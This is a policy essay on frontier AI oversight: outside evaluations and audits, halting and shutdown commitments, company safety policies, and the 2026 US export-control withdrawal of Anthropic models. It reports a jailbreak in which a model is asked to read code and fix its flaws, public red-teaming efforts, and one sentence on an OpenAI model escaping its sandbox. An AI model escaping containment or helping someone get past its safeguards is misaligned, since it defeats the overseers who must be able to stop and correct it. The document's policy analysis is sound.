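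After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow basic rules such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. A contract for testing before release might not protect evaluators in this way if the company dislikes their results.

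### How California and New York dropped audits and Illinois kept them

The American debate has mostly been about audits, which check whether a company did what the law and its own policy require. Unlike an evaluator, who tests the model, an auditor may never use it.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire outside auditors. New York's RAISE Act originally would also have required large developers to retain auditors to verify their compliance and submit annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* shows that it had been removed by June 2025, before the governor's changes to the bill.

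In the same month, an expert group that Newsom had commissioned after his veto recommended third-party audits, calling transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". A California Assembly committee took up the idea in July and added yearly audits to SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), explains that the audits would have started only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the technology industry had renewed its objections to the bill.

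The July version of the bill also had stronger disclosure rules. It would have required developers to publish how much access outside evaluators received before release, for how long, and with what restrictions. If releasing the model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it was going ahead.

By September, legislators had removed the audits and simplified the disclosures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the new version, lists the audits first among the provisions cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three more opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it, though that doesn't show that the company wanted audits. Under the final law, a developer that used no outside evaluators only has to disclose that fact. The final RAISE Act takes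 the same approach.

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

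The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, where and why it materially deviated, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

An Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own policy and doesn't set a level of safety, so a company whose policy promised only refusal training could pass every year. The audit would be much more useful for catching a company that had quietly stopped following a strong policy, since outsiders have few other ways to find out.

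| | Standard for safeguards | Outside tests of the model | Outside audit of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Robust enough to keep the risk acceptable, with a safety margin | Required, with two exemptions | Where appropriate |
| California and New York | Set by the company's own policy | Optional, but the company must disclose their extent | Not required |
| Illinois | Set by the company's own policy | Optional, but the company must disclose their extent | Yearly from 2028 |

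A developer can also satisfy the Illinois act by complying with federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but the state may designate only rules that require comparable audits. This provision would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress overrode the state law entirely.

### What the evaluation network agrees on

Audits and outside tests depend on sound methods for measuring what a model can do. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes an emerging agreement across countries that current evaluations fall short.

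The main intergovernmental effort to improve them is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The network published eight areas of consensus in February 2026, after a meeting in San Diego. They appear in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the network. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and use that purpose to choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts,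 and make them more reliable by estimating uncertainty and testing under realistic conditions. They should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another. They should also explain their methods so others can repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and put the main findings in terms non-specialists understand.

Few scientists would object to any of this. The harder matters are among the five questions the network left open:

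- whether evaluations should rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm;
- what evaluators with limited money and time should test first;
- which methods and results they should keep secret;
- how flexible report templates should be;
- how to test a whole system, with its tools and software, instead of the model alone.

The question about risk models matters most for safeguards. For instance, without a theory of how plans turn into attacks, nobody can tell from the scores in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial with Claude Opus 4 how much protection the model needs.

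Members have since worked on some of the gaps. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on testing systems, sharing information and setting priorities. The three papers give the views of individual institutes, and none is about risk models or report templates.

The network's first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, trials that compare people with and without a model, and the interpretation of results. So the members have agreed on how to run an automated test of a model's knowledge, but not on how hard to attack its filter or what result should count as a failure.

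The Trump administration has signed no joint text that asks for a specific safeguard, but the United States belongs to the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the February statement. Governments can agree on good measurement more easily than on specific safeguards, because measurement doesn't oblige them to restrict anything.

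### Should companies grade their own work?

The dispute over outside checks was especially heated during the drafting of the EU Code. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". A company that finds its own safeguards inadequate has to delay a product, so it has a motive to read unclear results favourably. The Californian expert group pointed to tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

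The tobacco case proves that companies can conceal a danger, but not that AI developers are doing so. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all added protections when their own tests were inconclusive, which is some evidence of good faith. There is better evidence for the milder criticism that an honest company misses things, such as the 60,000 successful attacks from the public effort mentioned earlier. The developers may have known about some of these weaknesses, but a few in-house testers are unlikely to think of everything that a large crowd does.

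Companies raise four main objections to required outside evaluation. One is that the EU Code goes beyond the AI Act. They are right about the text, because the Act requires companies to evaluate their models but lets them do so internally. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Kodama and Chen cite Commission guidelines under which companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. This objection concerns who had the authority to impose the duty, and has little bearing on whether outside evaluation works.

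Secrecy is a more practical problem, because evaluators may need a version of the model with few safeguards, which a thief would also want. The rules partly address this. Illinois lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on site, and the EU Code requires evaluators to protect confidential information. The leading American developers have also agreed to let a US government centre test models before release, so they accept some outside access. A company could still reasonably trust a government laboratory more than a small start-up.

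The cost of auditing is hard to judge because the Illinois audits haven't begun. Even a $5 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million revenue threshold 1 percent of its annual revenue, and the largest developers a far smaller share. Four weeks of outside testing could cost more if it delayed a release, but evaluators can often work at the same time as the company's own testers.

The shortage of evaluators is the best supported of the four objections. California's legislators proposed waiting until 2030 because of it, and the EU Code includes an exemption for it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start in Illinois leaves roughly a year and a half to build expertise.

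A rough calculation suggests the shortage can be overcome. Suppose ten companies each release four new models a year, and separate teams spend 20 business days testing each model for each of the four risks specified in the EU Code. That makes 160 tests a year. A team working 220 days a year could do 11, so about 15 teams would be enough if the work were spread evenly. In practice, releases would bunch together and some tests would take longer, but even 30 teams would be a small industry.

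Few firms will train such teams until someone has to hire them, so a duty with a delayed start, as in Illinois, seems a better answer to the shortage than no duty. NAAIMES expects new outside evaluators to begin with automated capability tests, which are comparatively cheap to run on many models. But specialists who can break a biology filter and judge whether what they extracted would help a terrorist will probably remain scarce for longer.

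## Whether a developer must stop when safeguards fall short

Suppose the company with the biology model has worked on its safeguards for months, and testers can still get past the filter in ten minutes. Whether it must shelve the model depends mainly on whether it has made a halting commitment, a promise not to develop or release a model whose risks it cannot make acceptable.

### The Seoul promise and the EU Code

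The Seoul Commitments contain the strongest promise to stop. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the signatories' pledge to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard would bring its risks below their thresholds. The pledge makes no exception for cost or for what rivals do.

The law firm Freshfields notes that each company sets its own threshold for stopping. This is the weak point of a promise to stop, because a company could decide to count only the risk its model adds to the risk rivals' models already pose. Whether it had to stop would then depend on how risky those models were, even if its promise didn't mention them.

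Under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must act before proceeding. It can hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or add safeguards, and must then assess the risks again. The measure has no exception for a company whose competitors have already gone ahead.

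Both texts let the company choose its criteria, but an EU signatory has to justify them to the AI Office, whereas nobody can enforce the Seoul pledge. Under either text, the company could still offer the biology model to a few vetted laboratories if it judged the risk of doing so acceptable.

### The state laws and the lost shutdown duty

California, New York and Illinois do not require a large developer to commit to halting if its safeguards fall short. The developer could write in its policy that its executives will weigh the remaining risk against the benefits and then decide whether to proceed, and it would comply by doing so.

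If a company includes a commitment to halt in the policy it publishes under these laws, the state can penalise it for breaking that commitment. But the company can keep its most ambitious promises in another document. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its main safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it handles SB 53 and similar laws in separate compliance frameworks. California therefore probably could not enforce a promise to pause that appeared only in the main policy, though the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply.

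SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before training began, the developer would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training run, the model and any modified versions under its control. Its safety protocol would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer would have had to consider whether a sudden one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

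The shutdown duty was less drastic than critics sometimes suggested. It required a company to be able to shut down its model and to explain when it would do so, but largely let the company choose those conditions. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

None of the three state laws enacted so far includes the shutdown duty or the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York came closest, with a similar ban in the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, but the ban was dropped during negotiations with the governor. The Paris Declaration has since included the off switch as a voluntary promise.

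Unfortunately, legislators dropped the shutdown duty along with the more contentious ban. A company can lose a lot of money by shelving a model, but being able to shut one down costs comparatively little. That ability is also useful in emergencies that no threshold covers. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox. A company in that position needs to stop the model before working out which part of its policy applies.

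### What five developers promise

Without a legal duty to stop, the companies' own policies matter more. They change often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Policy | When the company stops | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a "High" capability model without sufficient safeguards; at "Critical", no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards |
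| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No general release of a model that reaches a threshold until an internal body accepts the argument that it is safe enough | Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | No release at "high" risk; no further development at "critical" risk that Meta cannot reduce | "Critical" applies only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe |
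| xAI, August 2025 | No release unless the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries; xAI "may" also shut down a running system | The release condition does not refer to rivals |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Anthropic reserved the right to revise this if rivals did not do the same |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delays for the most capable models, in two situations | Both situations depend on rivals |

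To use its exception, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a model. It must then announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's exception is much looser because the company says its measures "may" depend on others without specifying when they would.

The word "uniquely" in Meta's policy has much the same effect as a clause about competitors, which the policy lacks. If someone can already carry out an attack with a rival's model, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, so the duty to stop development doesn't apply.

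xAI's condition is the easiest to check, since it puts a number on failure where the laws and the EU Code do not. However, a test of restricted queries is only as good as the queries. A model could refuse 96 in 100 of them and still give a determined terrorist the answer that matters.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic used to have one of the firmest commitments to stop when safeguards fell short. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. Four smaller revisions had followed by July.

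The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter than Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to make a strong argument, at each capability threshold, that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

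Anthropic makes several promises that do not depend on what its rivals do. It promises to keep its protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now, including filters no weaker than the first version of its classifiers. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and will say when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if other companies' models add far more risk. An outside reviewer will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic also maintains a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

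The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. For such models, Anthropic makes two promises:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
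- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic and a careless rival are equally advanced. That is probably the most dangerous of the likely situations, because each company has reason to hurry and at least one has weak safeguards. Since April, the policy has said that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances too. The current version says Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders cannot hold the company to that.

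The change would affect the biology model less than the headlines suggested. If Anthropic had built the model, its promise to maintain its present protections would rule out releasing it with a filter that can be broken in ten minutes, whatever its rivals were doing. The change matters most for future dangers that nobody has a good safeguard against yet. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to wait for such a safeguard, but under version 3.4 it may be able to proceed without one.

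### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The fact that rivals would carry on is not enough to support the argument, because a pause can still reduce the overall risk. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless rival's have a 4 percent chance. If both proceed and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is just under 5 percent. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to 4 percent. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises the rival's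 own risk above about 5 percent, for instance because the rival gains enough customers and researchers to build more dangerous models sooner.

Careful companies may well make their rivals safer. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that other companies become more interested in a responsible practice after a few recruits have turned them down for lacking it. But he concedes that a company at the front accelerates the whole field. A pause would remove both effects, and nobody has measured which is larger.

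Events in 2026 allow a limited test of whether companies can slow down on their own. When Anthropic dropped the old commitment, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators, but OpenAI and Anthropic later did. Heath reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes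 Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

OpenAI is still one of the leading developers, so a short delay evidently doesn't ruin a company. But safety may not have been its only reason for slowing down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A commitment to halt could also require a pause much longer than OpenAI's few weeks, perhaps years if nobody knew how to make a model safe. Anthropic's worry about rivals would then be much more serious.

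### What exceptions do to other promises

Critics reply that a promise with an exception for competition fails when people most need it, and that one company's exception gives other companies an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them now regard every lab's safety promises as worthless, and ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

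People inside and outside Anthropic disagree about how firm its old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone involved with the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It also accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this. One critic, replying to the post on LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding.

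A company can also keep a commitment to halt by lowering the standard its safeguards must meet. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its policy so that its stricter security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It applied that standard to Claude Opus 4 later the same month. Anthropic reasonably explained that the main danger was many people getting access to the model without safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft by one of a few employees. But outsiders could not tell whether it changed the standard for that reason or because the weaker version was easier to meet.

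OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published clauses about competitors in 2025, before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. That doesn't quite fit the claim that Anthropic's exception undermined every other developer's promises. If developers do weaken their promises because others have, Anthropic was following an example at least as much as setting one.

The critics are more convincing about how the clauses interact. A single careless developer could allow OpenAI to lower its requirements and prevent Anthropic's second promise from taking effect. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors with highly capable models, and each has an 80 percent chance of being able to prove that its safeguards are strong. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four can is about 41 percent. In the other 59 percent of cases, Anthropic would have no duty to match anyone.

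Conditional promises could also lead companies to stop together. If several companies each promised to stop provided the others did, and they could check on one another, their promises would amount to an agreement to stop. A modest promise that a company keeps is also better than an absolute one that it abandons under pressure. But conditional promises depend on good information about rivals, and Anthropic warns that it will often not have enough to know which situation it is in.

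On balance, a conditional promise is defensible if people outside the company can tell whether the condition holds. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change publicly helps somewhat, and so does a rule in Anthropic's policy. When a decision rests largely on the danger from other companies' models, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the risk report behind it, and the report must explain how Anthropic compares with its competitors. Neither company lets an outsider decide whether its exception applies.

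### Proposals to slow everyone down

A rule that bound every developer would remove most of the case for exceptions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The sequel, published on November 30, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees, a limit on how fast models can improve their successors, and slower frontier development in general.

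Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this commitment has no threshold and depends entirely on what the company believes.

Anthropic has also started a small version of the speed limit on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing this with a period of 60 days or more discussed elsewhere in the essay. If Anthropic trained such a model every 90 days, its researchers would do without the newest one for about a sixth of the time, and could use the previous one meanwhile. The wait would therefore hardly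 slow progress, but it would give people two weeks to study a model before it helps build the next one.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They ask for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people, and say these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to this.

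Both plans need a measure of capability that competitors trust, which neither training computation nor pretraining loss fully provides. Anthropic addressed this problem in Kaplan's article of December 4. Reece notes that OpenAI wants companies to share each model's perplexity, which is calculated from loss and so also does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic has promised a fuller policy proposal on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

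Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Amodei's plan is too weak because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower work. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a purely domestic slowdown would not last long enough. Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

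The disagreement is mostly about how long the safety work will take. If a year is enough, the United States can probably take that time on its own, and Amodei's plan is adequate. If it takes ten years, only an agreement that includes China would be enough, and an early pause looks more reasonable. Neither essay settles this, and a pause that ends without a deal would use up part of the United States' lead.

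The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a domestic agreement from September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement is an exception to the administration's refusal to sign joint texts calling for specific safeguards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the agreement's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

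On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

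An order against all five companies would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least with respect to its American rivals. But the nonprofits face a difficult case, because California's unfair competition law normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, and the harm the nonprofits fear most has not happened. Using executives' warnings as evidence could also discourage candor, since companies that expect their risk reports to be used in court have a reason to make them less frank.

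## Who decides whether a model is released

A developer's promise to stop is easier to trust when someone outside the company can hold back a release, but few governments have openly taken that power. Most let the developer decide, and they differ in how much they learn before the release. The US federal government says it does not license AI models, yet in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two that were already in use.

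### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose the company with the biology model has improved its filter, so that experts now need 40 hours to get past it. The company now wants to launch the model. Suppose the model is also very good at finding software flaws, which matters because the US federal test measures only hacking ability.

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a company's executives decide whether to release a model, following the steps in the company's published policy. State officials can't forbid the release. Before launch they see little more than the public does, and the report on the model may not appear until launch day. If the executives skip a step that the policy promises, the attorney general can later seek a penalty in court, where the company can defend itself. A resident who thinks 40 hours is too little has no procedure for challenging it.

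In the EU the company still decides, but it has to send the AI Office a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't need to wait for a reply before releasing the model. If the AI Office finds the argument weak, it can ask for documents and test the model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Under the AI Act, a business that builds on the model can also file a complaint against the company, and a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about the model's risks. The company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine.

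In the United States, the rules come from the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026). A company may ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may choose those partners together with the government. Formally, every step is voluntary, and none depends on the model's skill at biology.

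Officials who object to the release can still use export controls, as they did in June. The company would then need a licence before any foreigner could use the model. It could sue, but the executive order gives nobody an enforceable right, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review. The company would therefore have to argue that the government had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

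In China, the state decides, at least for services offered to the public on the mainland. The provider tests its model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews them and passes them to the national office. The 2024 version of the national standards committee's technical requirements calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and for the model to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of them. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services.

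Chinese law calls this procedure a filing, but the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, regards it as a licensing regime that gives the state a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. That description seems fair because a provider cannot lawfully launch such a service without completing the filing. China's interim measures contain no appeal procedure. A company can seek review under general administrative law, but it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next product.

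Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so passing the assessment is weak evidence about what a determined expert could extract from the biology model. The EU's AI Office would know far more about that, but the company doesn't need its approval to release the model.

### How two models came off the market

The American episode began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release, and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing them only after they had been "proven safe". The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and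 xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The June order was milder than Hassett's remark suggested. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep the American lead in AI. One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing them.

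A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

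On June 12, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or take the model down. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got 90 minutes. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign person in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by ten o'clock.

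Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak that involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak.

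Talks in Washington stalled at first. On June 26, a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

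Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Several weaker models, including one with downloadable weights, could find the same vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, although the failure of the old ones had led the department to act.

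Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same.

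### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had an easier time. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and expected to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer, or a limit of around 20 partners at launch. When the limited preview began on June 26, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch on July 8.

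Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use new frontier models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied in the same report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government approves companies' releases.

The order also called for a written framework, which the administration finished in August but still had not published in September, according to CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The big companies have read it, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

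The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the records, as Hale (2026) describes in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. Despite the agreement, the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

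### The government's reasons

Officials say that Anthropic left them little choice. One told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Another told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", a remark repeated by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order. A person close to Anthropic disputes much of this, saying that the first call included no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

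The administration also worried that China might use a model like Mythos for attacks or copy its abilities by training on its answers, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Trust had already suffered in the spring. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic got approval to give Mythos to a list of 111 organisations, then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China.

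The best argument for what the government did is that it had to act quickly. If a jailbreak really had given hundreds of millions of people superhuman hacking ability, waiting for a hearing would have been foolish. Any workable system needs somebody who can act within hours. But the public evidence suggests the problem was smaller. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which is not neutral, and the government could correct the record by publishing its own.

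Export controls were also poorly suited to the purpose. They formally targeted foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. They also cut off friendly governments. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that allies were supposed to be using the model to strengthen their cyber defences at the time.

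Some critics suspect that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the June directive. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* sees the directive as a continuation of that dispute. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, denies any connection, according to Tom's Hardware. The restrictions on OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the White House, count somewhat against the theory, as does the end of the controls after 18 days.

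### Whether this amounts to licensing

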